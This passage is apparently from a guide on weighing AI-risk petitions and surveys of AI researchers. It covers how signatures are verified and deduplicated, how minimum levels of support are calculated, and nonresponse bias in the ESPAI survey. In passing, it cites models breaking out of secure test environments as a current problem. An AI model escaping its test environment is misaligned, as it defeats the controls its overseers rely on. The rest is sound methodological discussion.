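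One of those six is "Roon", the pseudonym of a well-known OpenAI employee. He wrote that he had signed under his real name and the organisers had preferred to list the pseudonym. So the organisers knew who he was, but the list does not always show the name a signer entered. The list also includes a researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit group, although its heading describes the signers as employees of frontier AI companies. To find out how many people signed from a given company, a reader should count that company's entries and ignore the overall total.

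Employment checks also go out of date. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni appear on the July list as OpenAI staff, but OpenAI dismissed them in October. Their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives the number of OpenAI signers as 394, which is best read as the number who worked there when they signed.

### Anonymity makes duplicates harder to find

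To recognise a second signature from the same person, organisers have to keep some information from the first. If they delete an anonymous signer's details after 24 hours and keep nothing else, they can catch a duplicate only within that time. They may miss someone who signs anonymously and later, encouraged by seeing colleagues' names, signs again openly.

If every anonymous entry on the July copy of *Pacing the Frontier* were a repeat, 867 people would still have signed, assuming the named entries are genuine. For the number of people to be 10% below the published total, 113 of the 267 anonymous entries, or 42%, would have to be repeats. With half of 450 entries anonymous, as on the February letter, a 10% shortfall would take 45 repeats out of 225, or 20%. Honest mistakes are unlikely to produce that many. A saboteur might, but would need a supply of work addresses or convincing badges.

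Organisers still have good reason to delete the data. IPTF cites the 2004 petition for a recall vote against Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. A member of the National Assembly published the list of signers with their national identity numbers, and public-sector workers on it lost their jobs. In 2018 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Venezuela responsible for dismissals based on the list.

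One compromise is to delete each email address but keep a hash of it, which is a string of characters that nobody can convert back into the address. The same address always gives the same string, so organisers can still spot duplicate signatures. Hashing alone doesn't protect signers, because company addresses follow predictable patterns. Someone who obtained the strings could hash 10,000 staff addresses in less than a second and see which ones matched. Organisers can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation and destroying the key when the petition closes. Until then, anyone who obtained both the key and the strings, through hacking or a court order, could still identify the signers.

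IPTF has built a demonstration system that does not hold such a list. Each signer has a credential containing a secret. When they sign, their device combines material derived from that secret with the petition's identifier to produce a tag. It also produces a cryptographic proof that the signer holds a valid credential, without revealing whose it is. Signing the same petition again would produce the same tag, so the system rejects the second attempt. A different petition produces a different tag, which makes it hard to follow one person across petitions. After a two-week period for disputes, the device erases the material it used, so that someone who later seizes the device cannot reconstruct the signature.

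The demonstration is far from usable. It handles six signatures per batch and 200 per petition, and signers state their own characteristics, such as nationality, without proof. It also relies on a separate system to ensure that nobody holds two credentials, which is the hardest part of checking uniqueness. IPTF warns that a category with only a handful of signers effectively identifies them, which no cryptography can prevent. On *Pacing the Frontier*, "Anonymous" at Google could be any of many thousands of people, but there are also anonymous entries from the start-ups Imbue and humans&, which have far fewer employees.

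Ring signatures are an older tool for the same purpose. They prove that one person on a list signed a message without showing which one. The signer needs only the other people's public keys, which are published codes used to check digital signatures. *Today's ring signatures and related tools* explains that basic ring signatures do not stop one person from appearing as several, but a "linked" version does, by marking signatures from the same signer. The main obstacle is that few employees of AI companies have published keys. The same post describes StealthNote, which lets people post anonymously as members of an organisation by using its Google Workspace accounts. That would prove employment without disclosing a name, though a petition would still need a way to count each account only once.

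### Signing with a researcher's ID

There are two ways to sign the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on AI. Its signing page, *Sign the Declaration*, recommends logging in with ORCID, a free registry that gives each researcher a permanent number. Signers who log in get a badge that links to their ORCID profile. Researchers without an ORCID number can use a single-use email link that expires after 20 minutes.

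ORCID sign-in shows that the signer controls an ORCID record, but this is limited proof of identity because anyone can open a record and researchers fill in much of it themselves. It is still useful because readers can follow the link and look at the person's publications and career, which take much more effort to fake than an email account.

Signers who use the email route type in their own display name, and those with an academic address get a badge showing its domain. The badge shows a connection with the university but not the signer's rank, so a student at Delft University of Technology has the same kind of badge as a professor would. Some entries have no badge, as one would expect for people who signed with a personal address.

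Neither ORCID nor email signing rules out duplicates. The organisers store no email address for people who sign with ORCID, and they remove everyone else's full address after a short moderation period. If someone signed both ways, the two entries would have little in common except the typed name. Every signature is public, so anyone can sort the list alphabetically and look for repeated names. This would take a few minutes for the 4,443 signatories listed in June 2026, but it doesn't work for the 267 entries that read "Anonymous".

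### A checklist, and some warning signs

Someone who has to rely on a list of signatures, or is about to collect one, should settle these points:

- Which of the five things did the organisers check, and did they check them for every signature or only for the names at the top?
- Did they check names before publishing them or afterwards?
- On what date did each signer belong to the group?
- How many signers are anonymous, and what did the organisers keep in order to spot repeats?
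- Have they said how many entries they rejected, or what mistakes they found?
- Do names picked at random from the list hold up?

A reader checking a sample of signatures should pick names at random from the whole list, because organisers take most care with those at the top. If 20 random names are all genuine, the reader can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the names on the list are false. If 60 are all genuine, that limit falls to 5%. Contacting people is better than searching for them online, because a search shows only that a person of that name exists.

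A famous person's signature is suspect if they have said nothing about the petition in public, especially if the petition goes against their interests, as the pause letter went against Altman's. Misspelt job titles are another bad sign. So is a false name that reappears after the organisers remove it, because it means they have not fixed the cause.

The totals reported for *Pacing the Frontier* on different dates are also consistent with each other. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July. The petition's site showed 1,171 a day later, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August, 17% more than five days earlier. The number of OpenAI signers rose 19%, from 330 in July to 394 by October.

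On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask counted 1,095 signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the copy of the list from that day has 1,054. The whole petition had gained only 37 signatures by the next day, too few to explain the difference. Trask had searched the web page for each company's name, which also picks up names beside signers' comments and counts an entry such as "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic" twice. Readers should find out how each person counted before treating a discrepancy as evidence of false signatures.

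The total on a Change.org petition normally falls at times because the platform removes duplicates and suspicious addresses, so a fall is not necessarily a bad sign. If organisers don't explain one, a reader can compare the names in two archived copies of the page and ask the people whose names have disappeared whether they ever signed.

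## Deciding what a petition's signatures show

Even if every signature on a petition is genuine and nobody signed twice, a reader has to work out what the signers agreed to, who had the chance to sign, and what the people who didn't sign think. The list of names doesn't show what non-signers think, and the answers to the first two questions differ a lot between the best-known petitions on AI risk.

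### Four requests in three years

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause only in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter's signers included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors by 31 March. The total number of signers later passed 30,000.

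The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published two months later, did not mention any specific measure, and that change brought in different signatories. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists Elon Musk as the only leader of an AI company who signed the pause letter. This is about right, though it omits Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, which did not commit their companies to anything.

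The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* was far more demanding because it called for a prohibition with no end date. Its signers were also more varied. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

The request in *Pacing the Frontier* is milder still. Its signers ask for tools to pace AI development but do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Some news coverage blurred the difference, including ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

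| Petition | What signers asked for | Whose names the organisers published | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt in training models above GPT-4 | Anyone who passed the checks | More than 30,000 |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | Experts and public figures | More than 350 at launch |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Anyone who passed the checks | 134,015 by 2026 |
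| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for building tools to pace AI | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August |

The totals in the last column differ because the organisers asked for different things and opened their lists to different people, so the sharp rise between 2023 and 2025 and the 99% fall over the following nine months don't measure changes in concern. Even if organisers repeated the same text, the totals would show a trend only if each petition had similar publicity, ran for the same length of time and started its count from zero.

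Comparing the names doesn't help much either. At least 15 people signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, and several had changed jobs in between. Dawn Song signed the first as a professor at Berkeley and the second as a vice-president at Meta. Anca Dragan had moved from Berkeley to Google. Some of the support inside AI companies in 2026 therefore came from people who were already worried when the companies hired them.

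### What the list leaves out

Organisers of petitions rarely publish how many people they asked. The Future of Life Institute consulted a few experts, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, when it wrote the pause letter, and the other signers first heard of it when somebody asked them to sign. A count of those requests would have let readers treat the prominent names as a crude survey. If 100 of 150 prominent people asked had signed, the letter had wide support among them. If it took 2,000 requests to get those 100 signatures, either the letter lacked wide support among those asked or most of them ignored the message.

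People who disagree with a petition have to say so elsewhere. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counted 235 companies among its signers. That number can't be subtracted from the number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, because it is a count of companies. The two positions are also compatible, since OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*.

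Signatures also spread through personal contacts. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating before it came out, so at least some of the first day's names must have come from colleagues passing it around. Two teams with the same opinions could therefore produce quite different numbers of signatures if a member of one team keeps posting the link in its chat.

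Organisers also choose wording that many people can accept. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports *Pacing the Frontier*, says its ambiguity is deliberate. Its organisers wrote about "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written about a pause, asked for preparation instead of immediate action, and did not spell out the danger to human survival. People could therefore sign without believing that the danger is extreme or that it is time to slow down.

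Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, went through the text clause by clause and thought it too soft. He singled out the phrase "address emerging risks", suspecting that readers would think of current problems, such as models breaking out of secure test environments, while signers could have in mind machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this acceptable given the number and seniority of the signers. Whether or not the ambiguity was good tactics, a signature shows agreement only with the mildest reasonable reading of the text.

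Employers can also affect the count. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Their staff could sign without contradicting the company, and some may have signed because their bosses had. At Meta, by contrast, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article on the same day arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was the greater danger, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta's chief scientist still signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

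A Meta employee's signature is probably better evidence of personal conviction than an Anthropic employee's, because signing went against the stated view of Meta's chief executive. For the same reason, the number of Meta signers is weaker evidence of how many Meta employees agree.

### Calculating a minimum share

When a petition is open only to a group of known size, such as a company's staff, a reader can calculate the lower limit on its support:

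minimum share = number of signers in the group / number of people in the group

If sources disagree about the size of the group, the largest credible number is the safest one to use, because underestimating the size makes the minimum too high.

The first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Staff numbers are harder to find. Andrew Trask, whose count of signers was slightly too high, found 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at "Google / DeepMind" on LinkedIn on 28 July (reproduced by thezvi). Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated that month, puts OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,500, less than half the LinkedIn figure. The chart's figure may be out of date, since Fortune (2026) had reported in March that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000. LinkedIn's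 count can include contractors and people who have left, because people fill in their own profiles.

*Meta shares drop as Q2 profit declines due to legal expenses* (Ortutay, 2026) gives an official figure of 75,472 Meta employees at the end of June, including about 8,000 whom the company was about to lay off. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 190,000 employees in late 2025.

| Company | First-day signers | Staff | Minimum share |
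|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | About 4,500 (Palazzolo) | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | About 190,000 (all of Alphabet) | 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | 75,472 (Ortutay) | 0.08% |

Trask's figure for Google was 1.9%, about 19 times the one in the table. He divided signers from all of Google by a staff number that seems to cover mainly Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The signers include a security chief at Google Cloud and many people who list their employer only as "Google". The list doesn't show how many signers work at Google DeepMind, so it can't be used to calculate a minimum percentage for the laboratory.

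The Anthropic figure is the most informative. Nearly a tenth of the company's staff, at least, supported the request on the first day. If a quarter of their entries turned out to be repeats, the minimum would still be about 7%. That is enough to show that more than a handful of malcontents at Anthropic want such tools, but not that most of the staff do. Proving that would have required 2,784 Anthropic names, more than five times as many as were on the list.

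The minimum can rise as more people sign, even if nobody changes their mind. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed, which raises the company's minimum from 3.2% to 3.8% if the LinkedIn figure for July still applies.

The minimum level of support that signatures establish in a group can look very high if the reader chooses the group after seeing the names. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines all signed, which puts support among them at 100%, but those four were chosen because they signed. A fair test would start from a list of AI companies drawn up beforehand, including xAI, which thezvi noted was conspicuously missing from the signatories.

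### Why the shares do not rank the companies

Each share in the table is the share of staff who agree with the text multiplied by the proportion of those people who signed it, and both are unknown. The table therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are about three times as concerned as OpenAI's or over a hundred times as concerned as Meta's.

By the published figures, 9.6% of staff at Anthropic and 3.2% at OpenAI signed. If 60% of the staff at each company agreed with the petition, then 16% of the supporters at Anthropic signed and about 5% of those at OpenAI. Agreement could even be higher at OpenAI. The same figures would result if 40% agreed at Anthropic and 24% of them signed, while 80% agreed at OpenAI and 4% of them signed.

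Signing rates at Anthropic and Meta are likely to differ for several reasons. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, and the letter may have reached its staff earlier or through more people. Most of Meta's employees don't work on frontier AI and may not have known about the petition, although its signers include a network engineer and a content producer. Anthropic also has a reputation for hiring people who worry about AI, so its staff may well be the most concerned. The list of signers is weak evidence of that, and it can't show how much more concerned they are.

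### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred signers of the 2023 pause letter to ask why they had signed. Relatively few of those who replied were mainly worried that AI would destroy humanity, although the public largely associated the letter with that fear. Many were more concerned about the speed of competition between companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many also doubted that a six-month pause would happen, or that it would achieve much if it did. The sample is small and includes only early signers who were willing to talk to students, so the proportions may not hold for the other 30,000. The replies still show that a person could sign the letter without expecting a pause or fearing extinction.

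The institute did not claim otherwise. Its FAQ page accepts that not all signers "agree with us a hundred percent".

Some of the researchers the letter cited objected to it. The first footnote referred to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. In a published reply, they accused the letter's organisers of dwelling on hypothetical future dangers and neglecting present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to how the letter used her work. She told Reuters that AI did not have to reach human-level intelligence to make existential threats worse.

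Two months later Dori-Hacohen signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. This was consistent with her research on how existing AI could contribute to dangers such as nuclear war. A reader who sorted researchers into "worried" and "not worried" by their response to the pause letter would have put her in the wrong group. The footnote also shows that being cited in a petition is not evidence that a researcher supports it.

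The first-day list of signatures for *Pacing the Frontier* includes 70 public comments, from about 6% of the signers. The commenters agree on the request but on little else. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

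Other signers had doubts about the request itself. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvise in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he feared that companies would capture the regulators. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing would mean.

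According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that he had talked to many signers and "they don't want a pause". That may be true of most signers, but the comments by Clyde and Carroll show that it isn't true of all. Nobody can say what proportion of signers share their view, because people who write a comment have probably thought about the issue more than people who only add their names.

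Signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* also expressed different views. Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry, another signer, said there was no need to pursue superintelligence at all. Hardin quotes both in one press release.

### Petitions as common knowledge

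Organisers can reasonably answer most of these complaints by saying that they were not trying to measure anything. The Center for AI Safety wrote that its statement was meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of experts' concern.

A view is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows that the others hold it, and everyone knows that the others know this too. Common knowledge matters when people would act together but not alone. Suppose two rival companies would each agree to slow down if the other did. Both chief executives may privately favour a deal, but each fears the other would refuse and exploit the offer. An anonymous survey that found 70% support across the industry would reassure neither, since the other could be among the remaining 30%. If both sign the same public statement, each can see where the other stands and knows that the other can see it too.

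Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the various labs see that the others also think they need to slow down.

For this purpose, who signs and who sees their names matter more than the share of staff who signed. Amodei's signature next to that of OpenAI's chief scientist counts for more than another hundred from junior engineers, and the 267 anonymous signers contribute less because nobody can tell who they are. The letter did change some minds, including that of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, who became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI, largely because of the news about the letter.

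The ambiguous wording also weakens this defence, because signers can only create common knowledge of what the text says. Klingner wanted everyone to see that the others think a slowdown is necessary, but the text commits its signers only to developing the tools for one. Hadfield, for example, signed without thinking the current pace was dangerous. Rivals would have learned more about each other from a stronger text, but fewer of them would have signed it.

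The defence also doesn't cover organisers and supporters who treat the list as a measurement. In the press release for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "experts want to ban it". Some experts clearly do, but he would need a survey to show that experts in general do. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that *Pacing the Frontier* showed "strong consensus" across the industry. It showed that senior people at rival companies were willing to sign the same request, which is unusual, but even at Anthropic about nine in ten employees were not on the first-day list.

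## Checking who answered a survey of AI researchers

Unlike petition organisers, survey organisers can count the people who did not reply and can often find out something about them. The 2023 ESPAI is a good example because its organisers published detailed figures on who dropped out at each stage, and its critics have publicly debated what those figures mean.

### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

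Grace and colleagues tried to reach researchers who had published in six venues in 2022. Five are conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), where AI researchers publish most of their work, and the sixth is the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected from the six venues | About 21,800 | |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 | |
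| Addresses that worked | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
| Reached the end | 2,650 | 14% |

The organisers tried to reduce the effect of people's opinions on whether they took part. Their emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. They also offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. They first tested this on two groups of about 1,000 people each, and extended the offer to everyone after the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid one. Payment should reduce bias as well as increase the number of replies, because it gives people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to answer.

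The disguise was incomplete because the emails gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. Curious recipients could therefore find out that AI Impacts had asked about extinction before.

### What respondents said and how others report it

The question behind the headlines asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Of the respondents, 58% gave that outcome at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

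Journalists often misreport these results. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that "the leading AI scientists" put a 5% chance on AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median of very widely spread answers from the people who replied. That question also didn't mention losing control of AI, and the median for another question that did was 10%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against a second misreading, that "median 5%" means 5% of researchers expect disaster.

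The claim that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction comes from the 2022 round, which had two results close to a half. Of the 559 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes, 48% (about 268) gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Among the 162 people who answered the question about losing control of AI, the median was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more. Only 17% of the researchers contacted in 2022 took part, so the correct phrase is "half of respondents". In 2023 the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

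In the 2023 round, 15% of the researchers reached, all of whom had published at six leading AI venues, answered the survey. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence, if built, will turn out extremely badly for humanity in the long run.

### People who leave and people who never start

Survey researchers distinguish item nonresponse (skipping some questions) from unit nonresponse (not taking part at all). Critics of the ESPAI have raised both, and the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

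Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when AI could fully automate the job of AI researcher, was answered by 90%. Respondents had to answer the question about long-run outcomes to continue.

Some readers concluded that many respondents had skipped the extinction questions, because some questions had few answers. One extinction question in 2022 had 149 answers from 738 respondents. The organisers had sent each question to a random subset of people to keep the survey short, so most of the other 589 never saw it. Katja Grace, the survey's lead organiser, works out the worst case for 2023 in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a reply to critics. If the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned, and the 5% who skipped a later extinction question were the next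 least concerned, the true medians would lie at what now appear to be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

The 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering anything could have biased the results more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did something similar. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read through the questions and declined because many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If all 492 had shared his objection and would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, counting them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 32%. This assumption is too pessimistic, because people could see only three pages before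 they had to answer something, and human extinction came up only on the third, so many of the 492 must have left for other reasons.

That leaves 15,189 people, 82% of those with working addresses, who never opened the survey. They hadn't seen the questions, so their opinions could have kept them away only if they were reacting to the email or to what they already knew about the organisers.

### Who the missing researchers were

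Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Some kinds of researcher were clearly under-represented among the respondents.

| Group | How they replied | What their members answered | Effect of correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Less extreme outcomes, good or bad | Slightly lower risk |
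| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Median of 5%, as in academia | None visible |
| Authors with over 1,000 citations | 69% of the average rate | 59% gave at least 5%, against 58% overall | None visible |
| People who studied in Asia | 84% of the average rate | Median of 10% for extinction-level outcomes, against 5% for North America and Europe | Higher risk |

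The gap in response rates between men and women hardly affects the result, because only about one in ten researchers is a woman. Suppose women were 10% of the population and 7% of respondents, and were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Correcting for this would lower the 58% by less than one point. Correcting for people who studied in Asia would raise it, and Grace argues that an unbiased survey would therefore have found that researchers consider AI somewhat riskier.

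Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She told Scientific American that busy people like her would be missing and junior ones over-represented. The citation figures suggest that she is right about who replied. Whether it matters is less clear. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect on answers, and this is true if one goes by citations. But the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 5% falls steadily with time spent in the field:

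- 54% among people with at least five years
- 51% among people with at least ten years
- 48% among people with at least twenty years

The median for the last group must be below 5%. Still, correcting for experience would make little difference. About half of the respondents had five years' experience in their area, and if the true proportion among all authors were 70%, the 58% would fall to roughly 56%.

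Like weighting, these checks only work for bias linked to recorded characteristics, but the dispute is mainly about whether respondents differ in their opinions on AI risk, which nobody can look up.

### Did worried researchers reply more often?

People who work on AI safety probably replied more often than others. Grace says that they tend to know the survey and like it, and that a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. She uses another question to estimate the largest share of respondents they could make up. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", which the survey explained as having a particular interest in the subject. Nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose this answer.

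Even if all of these people put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more, at least 53% of respondents without them would still put it at 5% or more, and at least 31% would put it at 10% or more. So AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the main findings, even if they were especially likely to respond.

Grace's other argument is based on the respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", such as those who could not remember considering it or had discussed it a few times. They are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they were worried about extinction. Their median for an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median among those who had thought about it a lot was 9%.

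This is good evidence, but the median is a crude measure for this purpose. A fifth of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%, so opinion can shift quite a lot before the median leaves that range. A commenter on the forum post where AI Impacts announced the survey guessed that many people type 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". If so, people who had thought little would give 5% whether or not the sample was biased. Those who had thought little and replied may also differ from those who had thought little and did not reply.

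One table in the paper is best avoided. It shows 34% of respondents who had thought little, and 71% of those who had thought a lot, giving extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. These figures are inconsistent with the overall 38% and with another table in the same appendix, where people who had thought more gave a median probability of 5%.

Other evidence on the invitation is weaker. In 2022 Grace tried logos from Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts and others, as well as no logo, and each combination had a response rate of 8–9% before the later reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment. The 2016 survey was done when few people had heard of AI Impacts. It had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 survey and the same median probability of extremely bad outcomes, 5%.

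Some researchers refuse because of their opinions. In the 2024 round the organisers added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the survey, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace infers that something like 10% of nonrespondents might have such motives, though she thinks this is unlikely and says the effect would be small even then. But the effect would not be trivial if 10% of the 2023 nonrespondents had such motives and would all have given less than 5%. If the rest resembled the respondents, the 58% would fall to 53% and the 38% to 35%.

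The data therefore settle the argument about skipped questions and make it very unlikely that safety enthusiasts produced the 5% median. The four in five who never opened the survey could still differ moderately from those who did. If so, there might be no majority for "at least 5%", but a sizeable minority would still give at least 10%.

A critic on the forum suggested inviting only about 4,000 people and paying $100 to each who responded. At a 30% response rate this would cost $120,000, compared with roughly $139,000 for paying 2,778 people $50. Grace answered that offering $100 in the previous round had, if anything, lowered the response rate. She has since accepted that the organisers could pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. This is probably the most useful improvement available to anyone commissioning a survey, provided that the higher payment is offered to a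 random subset of the list. If the better-paid group replied more often and gave the same answers, that would be direct evidence that reluctance to respond has little to do with opinion.

### Objections that a higher response rate would not answer

Some of the criticisms would apply even if all 18,459 people had replied. Dietterich mainly objected to the questions, particularly the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which some researchers doubt. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it, because it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His answers are included in the 2023 results, so a completed survey does not show that the respondent thinks the questions are sensible.

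Critics also question the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American reports that some researchers are uneasy about AI Impacts' backing from effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to introduce it. Outsiders can't judge motives from response data, but the organisers published enough of it for them to check whether the sample is skewed.

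Mitchell's complaint about the choice of venues concerns the sampling frame. The six venues leave out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on the ethics of AI, so researchers who publish only there could not be sampled. Nobody knows which way their absence moves the result. People who study current harms might dismiss talk of extinction, or they might be pessimistic about AI generally.

A sample drawn from AI authors could also lean towards optimism, since people who doubt that AI will achieve much, or who think it too dangerous to build, are less likely to work on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of expert surveys. However, optimism about AI's abilities is different from optimism about its effects, since someone who thinks that machines will never match people has little reason to fear that they will take over.

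### Other experts, other figures

Other surveys have defined the experts differently, and most of them also asked something different.

| Who answered | When | Answers | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2019 | 524 | Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 2% |
| Language-processing researchers | 2022 | 327 | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
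| Authors at six AI venues (ESPAI) | 2023 | 2,778 | Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 5% |
| Authors of AI papers on a preprint site | 2024 | 4,260 | What one thing worries you most about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | Chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

The 2019 survey is the closest thing to a repeat of the ESPAI by another team. It sampled the same two conferences as the 2016 and 2022 rounds and asked about the same five outcomes, but its median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, against 5% in both other rounds. Differences in who replied are at least as likely to explain the gap as a dip and recovery in opinion. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a change in fairly few answers can move the median from 5% to 2%.

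The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers is now mainly of historical interest, because it came before ChatGPT and only 327 people took part from a target population of 6,323. In that survey, 36% called a catastrophe plausible, while in the ESPAI 38% gave a worse outcome at least a 10% chance. These figures can't confirm each other, though they are sometimes quoted as if they did, because a person who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% might well agree that it was plausible.

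The most direct challenge to the ESPAI comes from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had posted AI papers between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, with two reminders and no payment. This brought in a wider range of people than the ESPAI did, including social scientists who study AI and researchers who apply it in other fields. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) is an earlier report on the same 4,260 respondents, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate evidence.

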